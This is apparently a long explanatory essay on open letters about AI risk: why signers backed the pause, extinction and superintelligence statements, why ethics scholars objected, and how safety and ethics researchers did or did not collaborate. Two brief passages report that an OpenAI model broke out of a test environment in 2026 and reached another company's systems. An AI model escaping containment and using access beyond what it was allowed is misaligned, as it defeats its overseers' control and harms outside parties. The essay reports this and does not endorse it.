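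Timing may have influenced the answers too. Most of the interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May, after Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others had attacked the letter for neglecting present harms. A signer who had read those attacks had some reason to emphasise jobs and exploited workers. Since nearly everyone interviewed had signed, the study can't show how signers' worries differed from those of people who refused.

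### A signer who regretted it

The pause letter is long enough for almost anyone to find something to dislike. The extinction statement is a single sentence, but at least one signer did not endorse it as written. Two days after its launch, Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction.

Schneier, a security expert, had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. He saw AI as the same kind of danger, serious but no cause for panic, and thought it reasonable to spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics. The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to that word. He worried more about harms AI was already causing and about governments and companies using it to restrict people's freedom. He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

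Schneier's experience shows that signers could interpret even a one-sentence statement differently. Others may have read it as he did without writing about it.

### Signers' accounts from 2025

Hardin quotes eleven signers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* from outside the Future of Life Institute. Eight mention benefits of AI they want to keep, and several argue that those benefits don't require superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wanted tools that cure diseases, not machines that nobody knows how to control. Only two of the eleven, Stuart Russell and Mark Beall, mention extinction.

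In the 2023 interviews, respondents seldom gave this argument for useful tools without superintelligence as a reason to sign, although all of them were hopeful about some uses of AI. The Future of Life Institute makes the same argument in its preamble, so the signers may have taken it from there.

Some signatories wrote about human rights or child safety. Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, wrote about dignity and inequality, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote about children. Gordon-Levitt's reason is especially credible because, as Gizmodo noted, he had already written a newspaper article against Meta's AI chatbots. The press release describes Prince Harry and Meghan as "digital safety advocates", but Harry's published remarks are about AI serving humanity and don't mention children.

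Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Sydney who has worked in AI for more than three decades, explained why she signed in an article that Asia Times republished. Williams called bias, privacy and job losses important, but argued that years of work on them had not addressed the danger of superintelligence. She feared a system that would pursue its goals with great competence and no regard for people. Her reason for signing was much the same as the one in the statement, unlike Vardi's in 2023. Like him, she hoped the statement would start a global conversation about where developers are heading.

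Signers disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. Williams called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban", though Russell had said it was not a ban in the usual sense.

The website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes eight signers, some of whom emphasise the danger they know best. Maria Ressa, who has spent years reporting on disinformation, warned of "epistemic chaos" as well as pandemics and human rights violations. Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international chemical weapons inspectorate, wrote about irreversible damage. Lord Clement-Jones, a British politician, hoped the call would wake up policymakers and developers, much as Winfield had hoped the pause letter would. The website does not quote Kate Crawford, Rachel Adams or the children's rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, so it doesn't show why they signed.

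Gary Marcus signed with open reservations. He could not "fully endorse the word 'soon'" in the claim that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, and he had a different view of what current models do. He signed because he thought people had done too little to face the risks. People in the MIT interviews reasoned in a similar way, supporting a text they thought was partly wrong because they considered that better than staying silent.

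In *Global Call for Red Lines*, AI Safety Türkiye said it signed because it wanted binding rules where AI could do the greatest harm, and it cited nuclear and biological weapons treaties as proof that countries can cooperate. These are the campaign's own arguments, so the post mainly shows that the group agreed with them.

The signers of 2025 generally sound more committed to their texts than those of 2023, but this may be because of how their comments became public. Organisers have no reason to issue a press release quoting a signer who disagrees with almost every line of the statement. Struckman and Kupiec let the people they interviewed remain anonymous, which made it easier to admit to not having read the whole letter. Similar private interviews about the 2025 statements might well produce such admissions too.

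### What a signature can be taken to mean

The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute hoped to create common knowledge, which requires that readers be able to tell from a signature what the signer believes. Schneier did not fear extinction, but anyone who saw his name under the extinction statement would naturally have assumed that he did.

A signature is better evidence of what someone wants done than of why they want it. Everyone who responded to Struckman and Kupiec thought AI development was moving too fast, and none wanted to leave AI entirely to the free market. They agreed on this even though Perilli wanted OpenAI to carry on and Koppel wanted nobody to build anything stronger than GPT-4. Someone who signed the pause letter therefore probably wanted more caution and some regulation, but may not have expected a pause or feared digital minds.

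A signer of the Global Call presumably wants governments to agree on some prohibitions, but could have almost any in mind. The demand in the *Statement on Superintelligence* is narrower, so someone who signed it probably opposes building superintelligence under present conditions.

Where signers have explained themselves, their explanations are a better guide to why they signed than the text of the letter. Winfield's interview shows that he, a robot ethicist, signed the pause letter while angry about moderators' working conditions. Crawford's signature on the Global Call shows only that she supports some international limits, though given her research, it is reasonable to guess that she cared more about surveillance than about self-replicating machines.

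## Reasons AI ethics scholars gave for not signing

Meredith Whittaker signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. In a June 2023 interview, she said she didn't think the letters were in good faith, because some of the signers ran the companies that build these systems and could "unplug the data centres" if they wanted to. She compared their signing to a president announcing that somebody ought to issue an executive order.

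Such a plain refusal is unusual. Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru all publicly attacked the pause letter, but we can't tell from this whether anyone had invited them to sign it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) came closer to a refusal when they wrote that they were "not convinced" that reducing the risk of extinction was a global priority, which contradicts the extinction statement's only sentence. Seth Lazar had signed the pause letter two months earlier, so he didn't object to every appeal from the catastrophic-risk camp. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had already rejected a pause as "counterproductive" in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. Signing a counter-statement, as Alondra Nelson did three times in 2023, is even weaker evidence of a refusal, since some people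 signed texts from both camps.

Almost all of these explanations date from 2023. In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin and Zurich, published the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), which criticises ways of thinking about AI but doesn't mention the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Using an argument from 2023 to explain a scholar's missing signature in 2025 assumes that the scholar hadn't changed their mind.

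### Distraction from present harms

The complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction has three premises: attention, money and legislators' time are limited; such talk uses some of them up; and what it uses would otherwise have gone to people AI is already hurting.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen". They also complained that the pause letter presented the more speculative version of each risk, such as floods of propaganda, while they worried more about people trusting a machine's mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. In their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender named wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography among the existing dangers. Narayanan accepted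 that the long-term concerns were valid, but Techdirt quotes him as saying that people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms.

Lazar and colleagues argued that present risks were more urgent. They suspected that most signers of the extinction statement thought runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Governments could reduce today's risks without that advance, they argued, and if governments wouldn't, there was little reason to trust them with harder risks later. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) likewise puts the more urgent harms first, especially because researchers have limited resources.

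One reply is that the size of a danger matters as well as its urgency. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper prompted by a *Nature* editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should prepare for it. Another reply is that people can work on both. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in 2023 that it had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. But one institute's range of work is little evidence of where everyone else's attention goes.

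#### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic.

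Participants then rated various harms. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI would cause these harms or be capable of causing them. They realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. A negative value would support the distraction argument.

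| Question about immediate harms | February 2024, 3,000 in the US | May 2024, 1,500 each in the US and UK | June 2024, 4,800 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Could AI cause them? (1–10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would the impact be? (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

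Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 in the first experiment was clearly significant, and it is in the opposite direction from what distraction would produce. The −0.42, the only result that favours the critics, narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People who read the headlines about extinction did become more likely to think AI could cause it. Participants in the third experiment still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and as about equally serious if they happened.

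The experiments are fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the distraction argument is about limited resources, which ratings don't measure. A participant can give both dangers a nine, while a parliamentary committee can spend an afternoon on only one of them. The experiments also included a ranking of risks and a petition for responsible AI, which come closer to a real choice, but the article's assessment of the distraction argument uses only the ratings. Participants read only five headlines, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talk of long-term risk is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

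Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings about extinction do little to distract the general public or to recruit them.

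#### Money and legislators' time

None of these studies can show what governments and funders would have done without the warnings. There is some evidence that the warnings reached senior officials. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. Britain's summit that autumn focused on frontier AI, and California's whistleblower rules of 2025 protect warnings about mass casualties but not about discrimination as such. But the EU went ahead with an AI Act that covers software for ranking job applicants, and the United States passed a law against sexual deepfakes, so critics and defenders can each choose examples that support their view.

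Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed to AI safety research. That money was diverted from work on present harms only if the foundation would otherwise have funded such work, and it might just as well have spent the money on preventing pandemics. The third premise, about where attention and money would otherwise have gone, is the weakest part of the argument and the hardest to test.

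### Free advertising

Bender put this argument simply: if the software could take over the world, "it must be something amazing". Narayanan and Kapoor call this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a company's boasts. They pointed out that the pause letter relied on OpenAI's own paper for its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*) that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

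The Montreal AI Ethics Institute made a similar case in 2026, comparing the warnings to "fear, uncertainty, and doubt", a phrase the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s for an aggressive style of marketing. The comparison is a bit loose, because Amdahl was complaining about salespeople who made customers nervous about a rival's machines, whereas AI companies are warning about their own.

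The argument mostly depends on the warnings being exaggerated, because a true warning is worth giving even if it also impresses investors. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its FAQ that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but said existing systems could already do damage in the wrong hands. It mentioned researchers who showed in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons.

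The charge of exaggeration has become much harder to sustain since 2023 because the models have improved greatly. In May 2026 Bender was still describing the companies' warnings as a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Two months later an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. This falls far short of taking over the world, but it substantiates some of the companies' warnings.

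According to Max Tegmark, all the heads of leading AI companies in the United States whom he invited to sign the *Statement on Superintelligence* declined. If warnings about AI were simply good publicity, they should have been glad to sign this one too. The advertising argument therefore fits the extinction statement, which committed those executives to nothing, better than it fits the superintelligence statement, which would forbid them to build the technology they advertise.

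### Hiding the people responsible

DAIR, in its reply to the pause letter, and Lazar and colleagues, in their essay, objected to wording that presents AI as the one doing the harm. Lazar and colleagues argued that "risks from AI" suggests a machine acting alone, and that a "rogue human" using AI could do the same damage much sooner. They thought the greatest danger in any technology came from people who use it to gather wealth and power, and that the executives who had signed were best placed to do so. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said in May 2023 that industry figures talk about future systems to "position accountability right out into the future".

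Whittaker said that companies would have to change their business to act on Gebru's warnings about language models, whereas anyone could be frightened by Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about extinction and change nothing. Loi and colleagues apply this argument to investors, reasoning that profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone, so a company can worry about extinction without any effect on its accounts.

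The criticism is right about the extinction statement, which doesn't say who should act. It is less fair to the pause letter, which told the labs to stop. A person can also fear a machine and blame its maker, just as someone who fears that a dam will burst can hold its builders responsible. The 2023 texts did, however, lack any mention of liability for particular people.

The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of 2026 does have that, including criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases. The Future of Life Institute introduces it with a warning about "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". Whittaker signed it, as one would expect if responsibility was her main objection in 2023, though she may have had other reasons.

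### Funders and longtermism

Some scholars distrusted the people behind the appeals. Mitchell told Reuters that the pause letter asserted priorities and a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation. Tegmark replied that Elon Musk had played no part in the drafting and found it "hilarious" that people suspected Musk of trying to slow down a competitor. Musk launched his own AI company that summer, which weakened Tegmark's case but didn't prove the suspicion right. The misinformation researcher Shiri Dori-Hacohen thought it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a letter against propaganda. Misinformation had reportedly risen on Twitter since he bought it, and its new charges for data were hindering research like hers.

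Loi and colleagues describe how such funding can reach lawmakers. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but not of what Katz advised or whether Heinrich listened.

Their deeper objection is to longtermist arithmetic. If a research project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, it saves an average of 8,000 of the eight billion people alive now, so a health programme certain to save 10,000 would be the better choice. But if the calculation also includes ten thousand trillion people who might live in the future, the project's average rises to ten billion, more than any programme for people alive today could save. Loi and colleagues object that nobody can measure the probability used in this calculation.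 Estimates for human-level AI come from asking experts about something that has never happened, not from repeated trials such as coin tosses. They also object that the calculation leaves out the right not to suffer discrimination, because it isn't a quantity.

These are serious problems for longtermism, but a person can fear extinction without being a longtermist. A 1% chance of extinction means an expected 80 million deaths among people already alive. The software researcher James Koppel gave much the same reason for signing the pause letter, without mentioning future generations. The objection that nobody knows the probability also applies to his 1%, so the disagreement is about how to act when the probability is a guess.

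Distrust of the organisers has not stopped everyone from taking part. Gebru and Dan Hendrycks signed the same brief on the EU's AI Act in April 2023, Abeba Birhane helped Tegmark write the Rome appeal, and Whittaker signed the declaration from the institute whose good faith she had doubted.

### Remedies that are vague or unenforceable

Mitchell complained that nobody knew what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a pause would fail even with a clear definition, because language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons and the know-how is widespread. A four-gigabyte compressed model that they considered to be in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant.

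The laptop example is a good argument against trying to recall models that people already have, but a much weaker one against pausing the training of the largest models, which takes a great deal of computing power in a few places. The Future of Life Institute suggested a computing threshold for this reason. It also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted risky experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. But biologists at the time weren't competing for a market, and a fixed threshold would allow increasingly capable systems as training them takes less computing power.

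No pause followed, but that doesn't show that a pause was unenforceable, since no government tried to enforce one.

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, had a different complaint about the extinction statement. He told the Science Media Centre that he had worked on AI's social risks for over ten years. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, he argued that none of the proposed scenarios set out a specific route to extinction, which left people alarmed with nothing to do about it. The statement's organisers could answer that they wanted to show how many experts were worried and that policies could come later, but that may not satisfy someone being asked to sign. Dean Ball, who was outside the present-harm camp, had a similar objection to the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

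### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Some critics think the word "superintelligence" has no definite meaning. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even "artificial intelligence" began as a marketing term. The organisers of a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth needed a label that would cover their very different problems, appeal to funders and set them apart from a rival field, cybernetics. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they contrast this view with utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like "a separate species".

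Bareis and colleagues reviewed the academic literature on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched two databases for peer-reviewed papers and found 233 entries, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of them read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support, and a considerable number of papers that linked loss of control to consciousness or sentience. According to one, AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality".

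This is a fair criticism of those papers, but Bareis and colleagues deliberately excluded the preprints and blog posts that make up much of the catastrophic-risk camp's work. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also doesn't depend on sentience, because it defines superintelligence by performance, and a program can beat everyone at chess without being aware of anything. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, lists persuasion, hacking, research and politics among the tasks that count.

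The origin of a word doesn't settle what the machines can do either. A better reason to doubt the definition is that it is hard to test a system on "essentially all" tasks.

### What the 2025 texts could answer

The drafters of the 2025 appeals did not publish a list of objections they wanted to meet, so the best guide is the wording.

| Objection | What the 2025 texts offer | Could different wording meet it? |
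|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Both name some social harms in their reasons, but neither makes a demand about existing discrimination | Partly, by adding such a demand |
| Advertising | The *Statement on Superintelligence* would forbid the companies' goal | Partly, though any warning of great power may impress investors |
| Hiding responsibility | The *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions the companies' goal; the Global Call asks governments to act | Yes, by making developers liable |
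| Funders and longtermism | Nothing in the signed texts | No |
| Vague remedy | The Global Call has a deadline and asks for enforcement; the *Statement on Superintelligence* has conditions for lifting the ban | Yes, but more detail would cost signatures |
| Unsound concept | The Global Call avoids the word but says AI could "far surpass" humans; the *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it | Not in a text whose purpose is to ban superintelligence |

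One of the changes closely matches something the critics had asked for. In 2023 Lazar and colleagues asked whether there was "a democratic majority" anywhere for creating godlike AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes the answer decisive by requiring "strong public buy-in", though nothing suggests that the drafters had their essay in mind.

The Future of Life Institute's preamble calls superintelligence the companies' "stated goal", which helps with the problem of hype but not with the complaint about priorities. More careful wording won't persuade someone who thinks the whole subject deserves less attention.

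Changing a letter's wording does not change who invites scholars to sign it. A scholar who distrusts an institute's donors might sign the same text if the invitation came from a university or a human rights group. Birhane's part in the Rome appeal, which a Vatican foundation organised, is slight evidence of this.

### AlgorithmWatch's advice

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risk seriously, agree that future people matter, and are willing to borrow forecasting methods as long as the numbers don't obscure questions of justice. They also approve of OpenAI and Anthropic giving priority to tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They object to letting a long-term risk automatically outrank everything else, and they think real dialogue is impossible with anyone who reasons that way.

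AlgorithmWatch also advises against treating superintelligence as inevitable. It argues that policymakers should see it as one possible outcome that they can promote or avoid, and ask first what kinds of AI people want and who should build them. This criticism applies more to the companies than to people who want a ban, because nobody would try to prohibit something they thought was inevitable. On this point, AlgorithmWatch and the signers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* agree more than either might expect.

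Another suggestion is to look for slower routes to disaster. Loi and colleagues describe one in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with an existential threat when one comes. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by a machine with the wrong goals. They also claim that longtermists neglect such routes, but concede that this claim needs empirical research. If they are right, protecting rights now also reduces catastrophic risk, and there is less need to choose between the two.

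AlgorithmWatch recommends assessing how a system affects fundamental rights and studying AI in particular places. It found, for example, that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation failed to recognise and protect regional candidates during elections in Germany and Switzerland. A group following this advice could support mandatory tests of whether AI systems help users with biological weapons and still refuse to sign a text that ranked extinction above discrimination.

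## Scientific papers written across the two camps

Roytburg and Miller found that researchers from the two camps rarely write papers together. Since 2023, though, several groups have tried to set out a scientific view that both camps could share, with help from a few scholars who had rejected the open letters.

### How rare joint papers are

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers that twelve conferences had published since 2020 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". They then used a language model to check from the title and abstract whether each of the 11,831 matching papers was really about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms, and 609, fewer than one in ten, contained both.

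Roytburg and Miller linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. They then measured homophily, the share of links that join people in the same camp. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Each camp's figure is lower than the overall one because a link between the camps counts against both. For example, if two links join safety researchers, two join ethics researchers and one joins the two camps, four of the five links stay within a camp, so overall homophily is 80%. Three links involve a safety researcher and two of those stay within safety, so safety's figure is 67%.

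Those three figures fit together exactly if every link is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. That leaves no category for people who publish on both subjects, yet just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had done so. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out or assigned them to a side, which hides the people most likely to work with both camps.

The network had 1,233 authors with a pure safety record and 1,003 with a pure ethics record, so about half of their links would have stayed within a camp if they had picked partners from this group at random. Roytburg and Miller made a stricter comparison with two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. In one, they kept the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to. Across 1,000 runs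 of each model, homophily was almost never as high as in the real network, so the divide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Their finding about bridges between the camps is less impressive than it sounds. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results concern authors. The best-connected 5% of authors appear in 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the share was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

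Ethics researchers aren't a tight group. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each camp. The cross-camp figure was itself below the 21.5% expected by chance.

The keyword labels are also crude. Roytburg and Miller tested them on 225 papers they had sorted by hand. The keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also 41% and 56%, respectively, of the papers that didn't belong. The language model removed most of these mistakes, and its decisions agreed with those of human annotators more than 90% of the time. However, the keywords still determined which camp a paper belonged to. A paper on racial bias in hiring software that mentions validating its results would count as mixed, because "validation" is a safety term.

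The "safety" papers also only partly represent the catastrophic-risk camp's work. The study excludes preprints, which is how much of that camp publishes, and includes technical research on jailbreaks and robustness by people who may have no view on extinction risk.

### A consensus among 25 authors

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, sets out the dangers of advanced AI and a plan for dealing with them. They released what they called a "short consensus paper" in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

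The consensus was mostly among computer scientists. The 25 authors also include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Chinese scholars of AI governance, but nobody known mainly for research on discrimination. David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj probably come closest, since they helped write a FAccT paper that year on the harms of increasingly autonomous systems.

About a fifth of the section on risks, some 125 of 600 words, covers social harms and crime. Most of the rest explains how autonomous systems might acquire the wrong goals and escape control. Even so, Bengio and colleagues name both discrimination and "pervasive surveillance", while none of the five open letters from 2023 to 2025 names both. They write that dealing with present and future harms is "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and solutions.

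For that claim they cite a magazine article that one of them, Jan Brauner, co-wrote, and a list of policies from the Center for AI Safety. This support is rather thin, since the present-harm camp wrote neither. Elsewhere they do cite the policy brief on the EU's AI Act that Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak helped lead.

Bengio and colleagues make several recommendations that would help people in either camp. They want outside auditors to have deep access to frontier models, governments to protect whistleblowers, and developers to be liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Developers would also have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable, as aircraft makers do. Bengio and colleagues also ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The proposed research agenda includes reducing bias, but a company could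 meet the target by spending the whole third on keeping control of its models.

The demands on governments became slightly tougher before final publication. The October version, quoted in Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage*, required governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to "pause development" if worrying abilities appeared. The final version requires them to be ready to "halt their development and deployment" and to limit the systems' autonomy in important social roles.

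Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. But they don't describe how the 25 authors reached agreement, and they record no dissent. Much like a signatory to an open letter, an author who disliked the idea of licensing had to accept it or withdraw.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned a much longer assessment, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Panel members who still disagreed with the near-final text could have their objections printed at the end.

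Only Ireland's representative, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude that nothing they did would help. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. He thus combined a complaint typical of people who find AI risk exaggerated with one typical of the present-harm camp.

Bengio admitted that some important issues had been left out because the timetable was short. He had consulted very few civil society groups and kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest. By February 2026, 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies were reviewing drafts. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed both full editions, although neither supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

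The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025 with 96 contributors. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had more than 100, but its list of nominating countries no longer includes the United States. The biggest change was in the subjects. Counting from one heading to the next on the contents pages gives these lengths:

| Subject | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
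|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 | No section |
| Privacy | 5 | No section |
| Environment | 11 | No section |
| Copyright | 5 | No section |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy, including reliance on AI companions | No section | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |

Roytburg and Miller accuse the 2025 edition of concentrating on technical control and existential risk while "largely neglecting" bias and fairness. The page counts don't support this, since bias got almost as much space as loss of control, and the environment got more. The criticism fits the 2026 edition far better. That edition still covers fraud, sexual deepfakes and lost jobs, but a minister would need another source to learn about discrimination.

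Bengio writes in his foreword that, after consultation, the team narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, because careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high. He also didn't want to duplicate the work of a new UN panel. A shorter update in October 2025, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had already focused on capabilities, biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems.

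Leaving bias to others is reasonable only if others cover it properly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) has about three pages in total on human rights, information and democracy. It was a first attempt, and later editions may do more. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* instead criticizes the panel for not explaining how it ranked its priorities, and for dwelling on the inadequacy of largely untested rules rather than building on laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act.

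Bengio and the other contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it would be so severe. They agreed that the systems of the time could not cause it. The 2026 edition reached the same conclusion about newer systems, using evidence published before December 2025. It therefore could not cover an incident more than half a year later, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment. This wasn't a lasting loss of control, but it would presumably have warranted discussion.

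Neither full edition recommends any policy, so contributors who favour a ban on superintelligence can work on the same text as people who think a ban is absurd.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to agree on what safety researchers should study. An eight-person committee wrote a draft and sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. The committee revised the draft over several rounds of comments, aiming to include only "points of broad consensus".

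Six of the eight committee members had co-written the *Science* paper on extreme risks, and Max Tegmark was one of the other two. The wider group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and campaigners from ControlAI. Rumman Chowdhury was one of very few contributors close to the present-harm camp. Song and colleagues cite Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji on how to test AI systems, but neither contributed.

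The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research, not policy research, and describes technical solutions as necessary but "not sufficient" for safety. It has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control and later returns to the control of very capable systems. Inequality, privacy, jobs and market concentration appear mainly in a list of topics for field tests, which does not include discrimination.

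This narrow scope probably made agreement easier. Song and colleagues point out that Boeing and Airbus share safety information even though they compete, because an accident hurts both. AI companies and rival governments might likewise share ways of measuring danger. But the comparison works best for disasters that would harm everyone. A company whose hiring software rejects black applicants may lose nothing by it, so it has less reason to cooperate.

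They also discuss what a system should do when people want different things from it, which they call a "fundamentally unsolvable problem". They suggest methods people already accept, such as voting. An AI ethics scholar would probably want to know who gets to vote and whether a majority could use the vote against a minority.

The group met again for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its contributors include Dan Hendrycks and two members of the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies and civil society groups.

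### Evidence and the burden of proof

In July 2025 *Science* published a policy paper by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 others, with a more even mix of authors. Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, all known for work on the social effects of AI, wrote it with computer scientists and policy scholars. Only Dawn Song had also co-written the paper on extreme risks.

The paper began as a website in 2024. The version that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites had 17 authors, and three more joined before *Science* published it.

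Bommasani and his co-authors sort dangers by the strength of the evidence, following the Safety Report. Scams, sexual deepfakes, bias and privacy violations already cause harm. For loss of control, biological attacks and large-scale unemployment, the evidence is partial, though possibly growing. Loss of control gets only a brief mention, but so does bias, because most of the paper is about how governments can get better evidence. The authors recommend:

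- testing models before release, with help from trusted outsiders
- making large developers tell the public, as well as governments, more about their safety practices
- monitoring the harm that AI does after release
- protecting independent researchers, as the safe-harbour letter had asked
- strengthening defences that don't depend on AI, such as checks on people who buy biological materials

Bengio and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers of frontier AI, who would have to show that a system is safe. They argue that preparing too early does far less harm than being unprepared. Bommasani's group pays more attention to how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with, say, a search engine. If tests are inconclusive about whether a model could help make a weapon, the two approaches could lead to quite different decisions.

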